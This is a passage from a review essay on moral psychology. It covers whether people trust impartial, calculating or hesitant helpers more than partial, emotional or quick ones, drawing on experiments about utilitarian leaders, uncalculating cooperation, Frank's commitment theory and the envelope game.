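They also held a vote with real money. Participants voted on who should control $87.89 that a hundred donors had together given to UNICEF, the United Nations children's charity. The winner could pass it all on or keep any part of it. One candidate had taken the utilitarian side in a pandemic dilemma, and the other had taken the opposite side.

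| Measure | Impartial beneficence dilemmas | Instrumental harm dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a mayor on the utilitarian side (1–7) | 4.51 | 3.35 |
| Trust in a mayor on the other side (1–7) | 3.98 | 4.95 |
| Votes for the utilitarian candidate | 60% | 28% |
| The same votes after statistical adjustment | 50% | 21% |

Participants trusted mayors who wanted to send supplies wherever they would do the most good about half a point more than mayors who put their own country first. Mayors who accepted harm for the greater good lost 1.6 points of trust. Both figures are adjusted for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, and for which policy they themselves supported, so the gain isn't just due to participants trusting mayors who agreed with them.

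The votes are less convincing than the ratings. The impartial candidate won 60% of them, but the main planned analysis, which made the same adjustments, estimated an even split, with a margin of error from 34% to 67%. Everett and Colombatto conclude that impartial beneficence raised trust on both measures, but the ratings support this better than the votes do. The votes show that impartial beneficence hurts a candidate much less than instrumental harm does, since the odds of choosing the utilitarian candidate were nearly four times as high in the impartial beneficence dilemmas as in the instrumental harm ones. This difference narrowly missed the required threshold in a second planned analysis, although Everett and Colombatto's further models supported it.

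The choice of task may also have helped the impartial candidate. UNICEF helps children in many countries, so someone who wants aid to go wherever it is needed is a natural person to manage a donation to it. Voters had none of their own money at stake, so they had no reason to ask whether the winner would look after them personally, only whether the winner would steal from children.

Everett and Colombatto describe their results as remarkably consistent across countries. The contrast between the two kinds of dilemma appeared in all 22, and on the trust ratings it was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China and strongest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. But the contrast combines the trust leaders gain by being impartial with the trust they lose by accepting harm, and the loss makes up three-quarters of it. A country could therefore show the contrast even if its people trusted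 impartial leaders no more than other leaders. Everett and Colombatto suggest that people in countries with more family-centred social networks may trust utilitarian leaders less, but they did not test this.

### Impartial at home and impartial abroad

A leader who treats all citizens alike is impartial in a different way from one who treats citizens and foreigners alike. In their earlier paper, Everett and colleagues doubted that people would praise a national leader who neglected their own country's finances to support a poorer country. They suggested that we may prefer leaders who are "impartial within our group, but partial between groups", and cited research by Duck and Fielding in which people expected and preferred leaders to side with their own group.

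Both explanations of the role ratings predict that impartiality will count against a leader if it extends to foreigners. A minister who treats all citizens alike still cares about every voter, but one who gives foreigners equal weight may send abroad a mask that a voter was hoping for. If ministers owe their own citizens more than foreigners, she has also failed in her duty.

The pandemic results do not fit this prediction. In the dilemma about protective equipment, participants imagined that another global shortage was coming, so people at home might have needed whatever the country sent abroad. Even so, participants trusted the mayor who would share the equipment more than the one who would keep it, and 59% voted for the candidate who favoured sharing, as did 61% in the medicine dilemma.

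Colombatto, Everett and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccine Nationalism Counterintuitively Erodes Public Trust in Leaders*, found a similar result in seven experiments with 4,215 people. They drew nationally representative samples from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all had large vaccine surpluses. Participants, even the more nationalistic ones, trusted leaders who would redistribute doses to other countries more than leaders who would keep them. The preference appeared in both ratings and a behavioural measure, and for different diseases. Professional civil servants predicted the opposite, and a group of non-experts also failed to predict the result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how self-interested others are. If so, a government that hoards vaccines to keep the public's trust might lose some of it.

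Self-interest could still explain part of the preference for sharing. A country with a surplus gives up little by sharing it, and controlling an infectious disease abroad also protects people at home. "Wherever it can do the most good" might also be the participant's own city, so the impartial mayor had not ruled out helping them. The mayor who put the country first argued that other countries were responsible for protecting their own citizens, which may have sounded callous. Participants might have wondered whom else that mayor would leave out.

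People may also have seen greater need abroad as a good enough reason to override a duty to fellow citizens, just as Hughes's participants accepted strong justifications for overriding duties in private life. And a duty to millions of fellow citizens may be easier to override than a duty to one's mother.

People are less impartial when they have to choose who gets the help. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, Americans chose between two possible vaccine recipients who differed in nationality and other respects. Being American raised a recipient's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points compared with being from another country. *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a German survey about a less painful choice, in which the doses kept at home would serve as boosters. Of the respondents,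 48% gave priority to people in low-income countries, 33% preferred to keep the doses for boosters, and 19% did not know.

These surveys do not contradict the results on trust, because choosing a policy is different from trusting a leader. Someone might give the last dose to a fellow American and still think well of a leader who would have shared it. But the surveys are a reason not to assume that people would still trust an impartial leader if the sacrifice at home became large and obvious.

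It probably also matters which country the foreigners come from. Everett and Colombatto point out that people may judge a leader who shares with a rival country differently from one who shares with an ally. They speculate that this could explain why Israel, which has ongoing conflicts with its neighbours, was an outlier in the impartial beneficence dilemmas. The American survey gives the idea some indirect support, since the penalty for being foreign was 26 points for a recipient from China and 13 for one from South Africa.

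## Helpers who deliberate before helping

The helpers in the experiments described so far differed mainly in whom they helped. The husband in Williams's example seems odd because he stops to think before helping, and people who see someone pause like this have to guess why.

*Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, an article about one of the studies below, gives an everyday example. You are moving house and ask a colleague to lend you some cardboard boxes. She either agrees at once or hesitates awkwardly and then agrees. You get the boxes both times, but you may feel slightly differently about her if she hesitated, because she seemed to be working out how much trouble the favour would be.

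But she could have been thinking about something else. Perhaps the boxes belonged to the office and she wasn't sure she was allowed to lend them. Perhaps she had half promised them to her neighbour and felt bad about letting him down. Or she may have remembered that someone else at work was moving that week and needed them more. Each of these thoughts takes the same few seconds, but you would probably mind some more than others.

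### Checking what the help will cost

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested how people react to helpers who consider their own costs. Participants in two experiments played games for money. In the first, they could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the second, Jordan and colleagues measured how long each participant spent considering the cost. In both, observers trusted people more when they cooperated without calculating, and those people were also more trustworthy. Participants calculated less when they knew that others could see how they were deciding, which suggests they expected calculation to make a bad impression.

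Looking at the price is informative because only some people need to do it. Suppose that a favour costs somewhere between nothing and 10p. Anna would pay any of those amounts, while Ben would pay 6p at most. If the cost turns out to be 5p, both of them help, and someone who sees only the help can't tell them apart. But Anna had no reason to look at the price, and Ben did. Anyone who saw him look can guess that he would have refused at some higher price, and may wonder what the next favour will cost. (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak developed this reasoning into a formal game model in 2015.)

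Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment in a larger project. It was another registered report, with five experiments and 13,073 people in the United Kingdom. A participant called Player A read about a trust game in which one player had sent his whole 10p to a partner, who kept all of the tripled sum. Player A had 10p too, and could spend part of it to give the cheated player 15p. The cost of doing this was somewhere between nothing and 10p, and Player A could look it up before deciding. (It was always 5p.)

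Player A then played a trust game with an observer, Player B. Before learning what Player A had done, Player B decided how much of a fresh 10p to send for each thing Player A might have done. Player A decided what share of the tripled money to return.

| What Player A did | Share of the 10p that observers sent | Share of the tripled money that Player A returned |
|---|---|---|
| Helped without checking the cost | 63% | 49% |
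| Checked the cost, then helped | 61% | 44% |
| Checked the cost, then refused | 30% | 21% |
| Refused without checking the cost | 29% | 16% |

Observers cared far more about whether Player A had helped than about how Player A had decided. They sent helpers about twice as much as they sent people who refused. But they sent only 2.8 percentage points more to helpers who had not checked the cost than to helpers who had, a difference too small to distinguish from chance ($d$ of about 0.08). Among the half of observers who understood the game best, the gap was 5.6 points ($d$ of about 0.17) and just reached statistical significance. A second planned analysis gave weak support for a gap among all observers. Each observer considered every type of partner side by side, which should have made any difference more obvious, so the design is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

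The helpers differed more clearly in how much money they returned. Those who had not checked the cost of helping sent back 49%, compared with 44% for those who had. People who refused without checking returned the least, which makes sense because they turned down a chance to help that might have been free. But only about 210 people refused, and the gap between those who had checked and those who had not could be due to chance.

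Engeler and Raihani present their experiment as a replication of the earlier work, and *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought* calls uncalculated help a reliable signal of trustworthiness. The amounts that helpers returned support this claim better than the amounts that observers sent. Engeler and Raihani describe the effects that Jordan and colleagues originally found as generally small to medium. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) retested one result from each of 26 papers, including the one by Jordan and colleagues. They used 1,826 people for that retest, compared with the original 735, and FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications, lists it as failed. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that the outcome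 for one result does not necessarily extend to the rest of a paper. Still, people who check how much a favour will demand of them before doing it can expect to lose very little trust, at least from a stranger.

The effect of being watched has held up better. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, 22% of Players A chose not to check the cost when nobody would know, and 31% when Player B would know. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly three in ten of the people who didn't check in public would have checked in private. An observer who suspects this has reason to be less impressed by someone who helps without checking. This may partly explain why the trust gap is so small, although Engeler and Raihani did not test the idea.

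"Calculated" can mean that a helper considered what a favour would involve, or that they helped in order to impress people. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social penalties for good deeds, concludes that people are particularly likely to be penalised when observers suspect calculated or malign motives. But someone who checks what a favour will involve may not be trying to impress anybody, and a helper may make a show of not checking mainly to impress people.

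The stakes in these games were also tiny. Helping cost at most 10p, so checking the cost might have seemed stingy. Ruth and Daniel each gave up an afternoon a week for two months, and most people would find it sensible to check their diary before promising that. A larger sacrifice could make checking more excusable, or it could make not checking more impressive. The experiments do not show which.

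### Punishing without calculation

Engeler and Raihani were mainly interested in people who punish on someone else's behalf. Chasing a thief who has stolen a stranger's handbag takes effort and carries some risk, so it can be public-spirited. But it also harms somebody, and the punisher may simply enjoy that. A pause before punishing is therefore harder to interpret than a pause before helping. The punisher may be thinking about the trouble to themselves or about the harm to the person they would punish.

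In three of the five experiments, Player A could pay 5p to take 15p away from the player who had kept all the money. The experiments differed in how Player A could deliberate: by checking the cost of punishing, taking a long or short time to decide, or checking how much the cheat would lose.

| How the punisher decided | Share sent to less careful punishers | Share sent to more careful punishers |
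|---|---|---|
| Checking the cost to oneself | 49% | 51% |
| Taking time to decide | 47% | 49% |
| Checking the loss to the cheat | 46% | 48% |

None of these three differences is distinguishable from chance. But in each case observers leaned toward the more careful punisher, whereas in the helping experiment they leaned toward the helper who had not checked. Thinking first does not seem to hurt a punisher's reputation and may help slightly.

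When nobody was watching, 67% of Players A checked what punishing would cost, but only 54% did when Player B could see. They also decided about 8% faster when observed. They seem to have hurried or skipped the check because they expected observers to approve, which observers didn't.

Among people who chose not to punish, those who had refused without looking at the cost later returned 43% of the money, compared with 39% for those who had looked first. Engeler and Raihani had predicted this difference. Someone who won't punish even when it might be free is probably reluctant to hurt anyone, while someone who looks at the cost and then refuses may just want to keep the 5p. Among people who refused to help, those who hadn't looked returned less than those who had, because refusing to help even when it might be free doesn't suggest any concern for others.

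### Doubt about what is right

People can also hesitate because they are unsure what they ought to do, or because they know but are tempted not to do it. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people about two men who each find a wallet full of cash outside a grocery shop. Justin decides quickly what to do, while Nate can decide only "after long and careful deliberation". Some participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and others that both kept the money.

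Because Justin decided faster, participants thought he had better character than the other man when both handed the wallet in, and worse character when both kept the money.

Critcher and colleagues explain this by comparing a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger and drags on if they are evenly matched. A man who hands in a wallet at once therefore seems to have hardly been tempted, while one who takes a long time seems to have nearly kept it. Participants' ratings fit this account. They thought Justin was much more certain than Nate (6.17 against 2.33 out of 7), and the difference in their character ratings disappeared when the analysis adjusted for certainty. Critcher and colleagues also checked whether participants thought Justin was acting on impulse, which could have been another explanation, but participants thought Nate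 was more impulsive.

The wallet story probably enlarged the effect because participants judged the two men side by side and the wording made Nate's delay sound like a struggle. In a second experiment, with 553 students, Critcher and colleagues gave each participant one version of a story and stated only how long the decision took. Pamela is a badly paid mother whose rich employer takes a special interest in her young son. She suspects his intentions but has no direct evidence against him. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she answers after either three seconds or three days.

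Psychologists call this a taboo trade-off because it sets money against something people believe nobody should sell. When Pamela accepted the offer, participants thought less badly of her if she had taken three days to decide than if she had answered in three seconds. The test results that Critcher and colleagues give imply a $d$ of about 0.5. When she refused, participants thought slightly better of her if she had answered in three seconds, but the $d$ is only about 0.2, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

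The ratings of Pamela's motives show why the delay did her so little harm when she refused. On two 7-point scales, participants rated how much she wanted to protect her children and how much she wanted the money. The first rating was 3.9 points higher than the second when she refused at once, and 2.8 points higher when she took three days. So when she delayed, participants suspected that the money had tempted her, but they still thought she was mostly concerned for her son.

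The evidence is less consistent for good acts, such as helping, than for bad ones. The finding that people judge a quick bad act more harshly is strong in both experiments. The finding that people think better of a quick good act is strong when they compare two men directly but weak when they see only one person. In ordinary life, observers usually see only one person and have to judge for themselves whether three days is a long time.

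### When a struggle counts in someone's favour

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, found that people who accept killing one person to save five can gain trust by admitting that the decision was hard. The paper's first experiments used the footbridge case, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five others. In a trust game played for real money, participants sent 59% of their money to a partner who had rejected pushing the man and 40% to a partner who had approved ($d$ = 0.46). In the next experiment, with 292 people, the partner also reported that the judgment had been either "very easy" or "very difficult".

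Participants rated a partner who approved of the sacrifice as more moral if the partner had found the judgment difficult ($d$ = 0.55). They also rated that partner as more trustworthy, but by less ($d$ = 0.31), and this difference could be due to chance. Participants gave less money to partners who approved of the sacrifice than to those who rejected it, and whether the approving partners had found the judgment difficult made no detectable difference to the amount. When participants ranked four possible partners, they preferred those who had rejected the sacrifice, but the preference was weaker when the partner who approved had found the judgment difficult.

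Everett, Pizarro and Crockett wanted to know what people value in someone who refuses to push the man. People might mainly value the person's strong feeling that killing is wrong. In that case, someone who approves of the sacrifice should be judged better if they find the decision hard, since the difficulty shows that they have this feeling too. Or people might mainly dislike it when someone is drawn to calculating the greater good. Then someone who rejects the sacrifice should be judged worse if they find the decision hard, since the difficulty shows that they were drawn to that calculation.

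The researchers concluded that people mainly value the feeling that killing is wrong, because finding the decision difficult clearly helped partners who approved of the sacrifice and did not clearly hurt those who rejected it. However, partners who rejected it were rated slightly lower if they had found the decision difficult, by 0.29 for morality and 0.25 for trustworthiness. Neither drop is distinguishable from chance, but the one for trustworthiness is nearly as large as the gain of 0.31 for partners who approved. The results fit the tug-of-war account about equally well, since deciding easily made partners look better when they made the choice people favored, rejecting the sacrifice, and worse when they approved of it.

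That account also explains why a struggle can help someone here when hesitation hurts a helper. In each case, observers learn that the person was also drawn to the other choice, and their reaction depends on why they think that was. When a colleague hesitates over lending her boxes, the most likely reason is her own convenience. When someone hesitates over pushing a man to his death, the reason is presumably horror at killing him, and most people want a partner to feel that. Pamela's three days likewise suggested that she cared about her son after all if she accepted, and that she had been thinking about the money if she refused.

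The account predicts that helpers who choose many strangers over one relative will seem warmer if they struggled with the decision, because hesitation is evidence of attachment to the relative. For example, Susan, the grandmother who won $2,000, should seem warmer if she gave it to charity after a bad night spent thinking about her grandson than if she gave it without a second thought. If she gave her grandson the money after the same bad night, he might be less pleased to learn that she had hesitated.

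The earlier experiments on grandmothers offer a hint that this is right. When the researchers removed the acknowledgement of a duty to the grandson, a small moral penalty for favouring the charity appeared. But the acknowledgement had not protected the person's ratings as a friend or spouse, and acknowledging a duty is much easier than agonising over it. A direct test would need to keep the choice the same and vary only how hard the person found it.

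### Working out how much good the help will do

Daniel, who drove the patient to the hospital on Thursdays, made his calculation on behalf of other people, so the worry about Ben's price limit does not obviously apply to him.

Another of Engeler and Raihani's experiments comes close to this case. Player A now knew that helping would cost 5p, but not how much the cheated player would receive, which could be anything from 1p to 30p. Player A could find out before deciding. (The amount was always 15p.) Engeler and Raihani expected observers to think less of helpers who checked, but observers sent 63% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 62% to helpers who had, a difference well within chance. Helpers who had not checked returned slightly more, 48% against 45%, but this difference was not clear either.

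Players A were slightly less likely to check the benefit when observed (78%) than in private (83%), but this difference was not clear among those who understood the game best. So people show little concern about being seen checking how much good their help will do, and there is little sign that it counts against them.

People who refused to help seem to have been judged more favourably if they had first checked how much the victim would gain. Refusers who had checked later returned 25% of the money, compared with 17% for those who had not. Observers who understood the game well seem to have anticipated this, sending 27% to refusers who had checked and 22% to the others. These figures are uncertain because only about 170 people refused. But they make sense, because someone who asks how much a victim would gain has at least considered helping.

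The choice in this game differs somewhat from Daniel's. Player A could have ended up paying 5p to give someone 1p, so checking the benefit was partly a way to avoid wasting money, and a selfish player could have checked in the hope of finding an excuse to refuse. Player A also had only one person to help, whereas donors who try to do the most good compare many possible recipients and turn most of them down. Those who choose distant strangers may also pass over people close to them. Law and colleagues found that people disapprove of such help when it leaves closer people without the same resources. People could be objecting only to who went without, in which case they would think no better of a donor who chose the same charity on a whim. If they dislike the calculation itself, they should think less of donors who calculate even when every possible recipient is a stranger. Engeler and Raihani's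 result gives reason to doubt that people dislike calculation much, but their participants were not choosing between people.

### From strangers to family

In all these games, the helpers were strangers to both the people they helped and the people who judged them. Pamela is the only person in these experiments who deliberates about a relative, but she is deciding whether to sell a child, which is not really a case of helping. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) points out that earlier research has usually left relationship-based motives implicit, so participants have to infer them from who helped whom. Claims about how people judge a brother or a wife who hesitates before helping are therefore mostly inferred from studies of strangers.

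The inference could be wrong in either direction. A woman who asks her brother to help her move may expect him to agree before he knows how many flights of stairs there are, so it might hurt more if he asks first than if a colleague did. But she has also known him all her life. If he has turned up every time she needed him, she learns almost nothing new from one question about stairs, whereas Player B had nothing else to judge by.

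Williams's husband asks whether morality permits him to save his wife, not how much he would have to sacrifice. Still, she might reason about him as Player B might about Ben. Ben checked the price before helping, which suggests that he would have refused if it had been too high. Her husband's thought suggests that he would have left her in the water if morality had required it. She may find this worse than a limit on what he would sacrifice for her, or she may admire him for it, particularly if the person in the water is someone else.

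An experiment could test whether people object to the husband's thought or to his delay. One group would read about a husband who dives in immediately, a second about one who waits five seconds to judge the current, and a third about one who waits five seconds to consider whether he is permitted to favour his wife. If people think less of both men who wait, they are reacting to the delay. If they think less only of the third man, Williams was right that the thought itself bothers them.

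## Partner choice and emotion as a guarantee of future help

If the wife in Williams's example wonders whether her husband would have left her in the water had morality required it, she is asking what he would do in future. According to the theory of partner choice, moral judgments partly serve to answer questions like hers. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) review evidence that people pick partners for their character. Hunter-gatherers favour generous hunting partners, often over the most skilful ones, and in games for money many people would rather play with someone who has behaved fairly than with someone who has the most money.

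This explains why people want generous partners, but not why they should care whether the generosity comes from affection or from reasoning that reaches the same answer. The economist Robert Frank offered an explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions make some promises believable that would not be believable from a purely calculating person.

### Promises that a calculating person cannot make

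In the trust game, if the first player sends his whole £10, the second player receives £30. She may have promised to return half, but once she has the money, keeping the promise costs her £15. If she cares only about money and will never meet him again, she keeps it all. The first player can foresee this, so he doesn't send any money, and she ends up with nothing.

Now suppose she would feel so guilty about keeping the money that she would always return half. If the first player knows this, he sends the £10 and they both end up with £15. Returning the money leaves her worse off at that moment, but being the sort of person who returns it leaves her better off, because it leads him to send the £10. An explainer from Cambridge University Press describes this general pattern.

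Frank calls this difficulty the commitment problem. Guilt solves it here by acting as a commitment device, which is anything that makes a person stick to a course of action when they would gain by abandoning it. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that anger can be another, because an angry person will punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Anyone who knows this has a reason not to cheat them.

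Her guilt helps her only if the first player can recognise it. If he cannot tell a guilt-prone partner from any other, he will keep his £10. If dishonest people can fake the signs of guilt-proneness, they will keep £30, twice what an honest partner gets, until first players learn to ignore the signs. Frank's argument therefore requires emotions to be visible and hard to fake.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, cite evidence that emotions related to love are visible and hard to fake, and that people rely on them when deciding whether to cooperate. They add that nobody has yet shown this for love itself. They also mention an objection to Frank, that someone sincerely in love today could still cheat tomorrow. A blush shows at most what a person feels now, but the partner needs to know what that person will feel later.

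### Love as a kind of lease

*The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) describes Frank's comparison of marriage to renting a flat. A landlord would like to evict his tenant as soon as somebody offers more rent, and the tenant would like to leave as soon as a cheaper flat of the same quality comes up. If both did so, neither could count on the arrangement lasting long enough to be worth the trouble. So they sign a lease, which makes it expensive to back out.

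People looking for a spouse have the same problem. Nobody can meet every possible partner, so almost anyone who marries may later meet someone who suits them better. Frank imagines a wife who married her husband because he was the best bargain available, and who would soon leave him if the actor Tom Selleck bought the house next door and announced that he was single. If she had married for love, Frank writes, there would be "at least a reasonable chance she would remain". In his view, love serves the same purpose as the lease because it makes other partners less tempting and shows the spouse that they are less tempting.

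A spouse therefore has a reason to dislike being carefully compared with other people, even when the comparison favours them. If a husband tells his wife that he has considered the alternatives and she is still the best, she learns that his staying depends on how she compares.

Some experiments support Frank. Gelbart and colleagues cite one in which people who had been thinking about their love for a partner were better at putting an attractive alternative out of their minds. But their own studies mostly found evidence against him. They reasoned that if love protects couples against temptation, it should hold steady or grow as alternatives improve. To test this, they asked couples to rate themselves, each other and their ideal partners on a list of traits, then estimated what share of the available alternatives would suit each person less well than their actual partner.

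People with better alternatives loved their partners less. Among 191 couples, people whose partners compared one standard deviation better with the alternatives loved them 0.27 standard deviations more. Among 522 other couples, the figure was 0.16. When 166 couples answered the questions twice, a year apart, people whose partners compared less well the second time tended to love them less than before. When the three samples were pooled, there was no clear sign that being more in love protected people's satisfaction with the relationship from the effect of attractive alternatives.

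These correlations are modest, and the three studies measured love and satisfaction, not whether anyone left. The couples had been together for a median of 13, 27 and 40 years, and the yearlong study excluded those who separated, whose commitment had presumably failed. Love could also keep people committed even if they still notice attractive alternatives. But Frank claimed that love weakens the pull of those alternatives, and these studies show little sign of that.

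Gelbart and colleagues suggest that love works mainly by discouraging other people. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, Liu Yuchen publicly proposed to his girlfriend with a ring from a company that only ever sells one engagement ring to each customer. Every other woman knows he can never give her such a ring, whatever he feels later. In their last study, the more clearly an action showed love for a partner, the less attractive the person became to others. If this is how love works, a spouse can take comfort from what a partner does in public, even if the partner still notices other people.

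### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues' model requires less of emotion than Frank's does. A helper can be capable of leaving, as long as her partner would notice if she checked what she would have to give up to stay.

They call the model the envelope game. Two players meet for an uncertain number of rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The helper receives a sealed envelope. Inside is the amount she would gain by betraying her partner this time, which is usually low ($c_L$, with probability $p$) but sometimes high ($c_H$).
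2. She opens the envelope or leaves it sealed.
3. She cooperates or betrays him. If she cooperates, she gains $a$ and he gains $b$. If she betrays him, she gets the amount in the envelope, which is always more than $a$, and he suffers a loss $d$.
4. Her partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability $w$.

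A helper who always cooperates, with a partner who always continues, can expect a total of

$$a + aw + aw^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-w}$$

Suppose that cooperation pays her 1 a round and that the probability of another round is 0.8. The relationship is then worth $1/0.2 = 5$ to her. Suppose also that the temptation is 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. On average it is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 4$$

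If her partner leaves anyone who looks, she has no reason to cooperate after opening the envelope, because the relationship is over anyway. She might as well take the money, which gives her 4 on average. Leaving the envelope sealed and cooperating gives her 5, so she does better by never looking. In general, cooperating without looking is stable if

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \geq p\,c_L + (1-p)\,c_H$$

Now suppose her partner tolerates looking and leaves only if she betrays him. She will help him whenever the envelope contains 2, but take the 12 when it comes. This strategy would earn her about 8.9, so she would certainly look if he let her. If he gains 1 when she helps and loses 10 when she betrays him, each round is worth

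$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$$

to him on average. She helps him in four rounds out of five, and he would still be better off without her. So he has good reason to leave as soon as he sees her open an envelope, even if she then helps him. Hoffman and colleagues give the everyday example of a colleague who, asked to proofread a paper, first wants to know how many pages it has.

Calculation should bother people most when temptations are rare but large and giving in to them does serious harm. If the high temptation were 4 instead of 12, it would be less than the relationship is worth, so she would stay whether she looked or not. If it were 30, the average temptation would be 7.6, and she would betray him even without looking. If he lost only 2 from a betrayal, a helper who looked would still be worth 0.4 a round to him, and he could put up with her. Engeler and Raihani's helpers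 had little at stake, which may be one reason they lost hardly any trust by checking the cost.

People don't have to do these calculations themselves. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, as they might through learning or evolution, and found that cooperating without looking could become established. People would then feel that looking was wrong. But many of the simulated populations could also settle into another stable state, in which helpers always betrayed and partners always left. The model therefore explains how people could have come to distrust calculation, but doesn't show that this is how it happened. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) captures the same intuition in a game without repeated rounds, so the idea does not depend on a long relationship.

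### Love and principle in the same model

Hoffman and colleagues think the model explains why talk of a prenuptial agreement can hurt a couple, since it shows that one of them has considered what they might gain by leaving. The model also implies that love should survive a single temptation but not a lasting improvement in the alternatives. Gelbart and colleagues measured something close to a lasting difference in alternatives, so the lower levels of love they found count more against Frank's account than against this model.

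The model implies that people of principle, like people in love, make desirable partners, because it does not require a helper to leave the envelope sealed out of affection. A politician who acts on her convictions gives little thought to what she might lose by it, while one who follows the polls is likely to drop a cause when it becomes unpopular. Hoffman and colleagues use this difference to explain why people admire the first kind of politician and distrust the second.

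The patient would prefer Ruth to Daniel because Daniel would help someone else instead if they needed him more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people want politicians to calculate the costs to the public, such as deaths in a war, but not the costs to their own careers. Daniel meets this standard, because he calculates on other people's behalf. On most Thursdays nobody needs him more than the patient does, but one week a neighbour may have two sick children to get to hospital, and Daniel would have to take them instead. For the patient, other people's needs are the temptation that could draw Daniel away, and he checks them every week.

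This extension goes beyond what Hoffman and colleagues wrote, but it fits the finding that impartiality counts against people more as friends than as presidents. It also implies that only some principles should count against a friend. If Daniel's principle were to keep his promises whatever else came up, and he had promised to spend his Thursdays with the patient, the patient could rely on him as much as on Ruth.

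### Do people treat emotion as a sign of help?

In *Selfish or Selfless?*, Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) found across six studies that participants thought better of a donor's moral character when the donor felt more emotion before giving or felt better afterwards. Philosophers and economists have sometimes argued that helping out of emotion is selfish, because the helper enjoys it or wants relief from their own distress. Participants knew that emotional donors got something out of giving, but still took the emotion as an honest sign of concern for others. They judged donors who expected to feel good differently from donors who expected material rewards or a better reputation.

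However, Barasch, Small and colleagues report in a conference summary of the research that people do not view the good feeling from giving positively if the donor claims to have given in order to get it. This fits Frank's argument fairly well, because someone who gives for pleasure may stop when something else becomes more pleasant.

Judging a donor's character favorably is different from predicting what the donor will do. In four experiments reported in *Signaling Emotion and Reason in Cooperation*, Levine, Barasch and colleagues (2018) told participants whether a partner in a prisoner's dilemma had decided by emotion or by reason, and asked them to predict the partner's behavior. The table gives the percentages from the first two experiments.

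| Measure | Partner used emotion | Partner used reason | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: participants who predicted that the partner had cooperated | 61% | 23% | – |
| Study 2: participants who predicted that the partner had cooperated | 62% | 25% | 32% |
| Study 2: partners who really had cooperated | 64% | 27% | – |
| Study 2: participants who cooperated themselves | 36% | 19% | 35% |

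The predictions in Study 2 were very accurate. But the partners described how they had decided only after deciding, so those who had been generous may have preferred to believe that emotion led them to it. In Study 3, Levine and colleagues therefore told 692 people whether to rely on emotion or reason. Those told to rely on emotion cooperated more than those told to rely on reason, by 57% to 32% with an emotional partner and by 47% to 33% with a reasoning one. Relying on emotion therefore seems to make people more cooperative, at least when they are told to do so.

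Showing emotion increased cooperation less than predicted. In Study 2, participants were no more likely to cooperate with an emotional partner than with one they knew nothing about, although they were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had used reason. In Study 3, the partner's method affected cooperation only among participants who were relying on emotion themselves. The others mostly defected regardless of what they learned about their partner.

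Participants' predictions of cooperation depended on what they thought the partner felt, and hardly at all on how fast the partner seemed to have decided. In Study 1, predicting cooperation correlated at 0.37 with thinking the partner had relied on emotion, and at about zero with thinking the partner had decided quickly. Of those who thought the partner had mainly felt compassion, 94% expected cooperation. This suggests that a helper who decides slowly but is visibly moved need not lose trust, although Levine and colleagues did not test that combination.

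In Study 4, with 544 people, participants also learned whether the partner had cooperated. The partner's method then made no detectable difference to whether participants cooperated. Levine and colleagues conclude that emotion is informative about behaviour but is not a broader sign of good character. The result does little to undermine Frank's argument, which is about the next temptation. The game lasted one round and the partner had already moved, so there was no future help to guarantee. Testing the argument would require participants to keep playing with a partner whose first move they had seen.

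These experiments also differ from Frank's marriage case in two ways. The signal was a few words on a screen, which anyone could fake. The emotion was about a charitable cause or an anonymous partner, so an impartial donor who grieves for distant strangers could show as much of it as a devoted husband. The results support the idea that people trust emotion more than reason, but they are much weaker evidence about attachment to a particular person.

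### Predictable partners

People may want a partner whose behaviour they can predict, which is simpler than wanting affection. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *The search for predictable moral partners*, studied 1,988 Americans and 81 Dani people, who belong to a traditional indigenous society in Papua. Participants judged people who had either sacrificed one person to save five or done nothing. The researchers replaced the runaway trolley with a falling tree for the Dani, who don't have railways.

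Participants judged people who made the sacrifice to be less predictable and less moral. When the researchers made these people seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred those who did not make the sacrifice. Turpin and colleagues also found that the effects remained after they controlled for how typical the behaviour seemed and for participants' preference for others like themselves.

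In six studies with 2,646 people, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't*, found a similar preference in judgments of wrongdoers. Participants thought worse of someone who committed an assault for no intelligible reason than of someone who committed the same assault and a theft for a bad but intelligible reason. They also thought the first person was less predictable. A wish for loving or committed partners can't easily explain this result, because neither offender looks like one.

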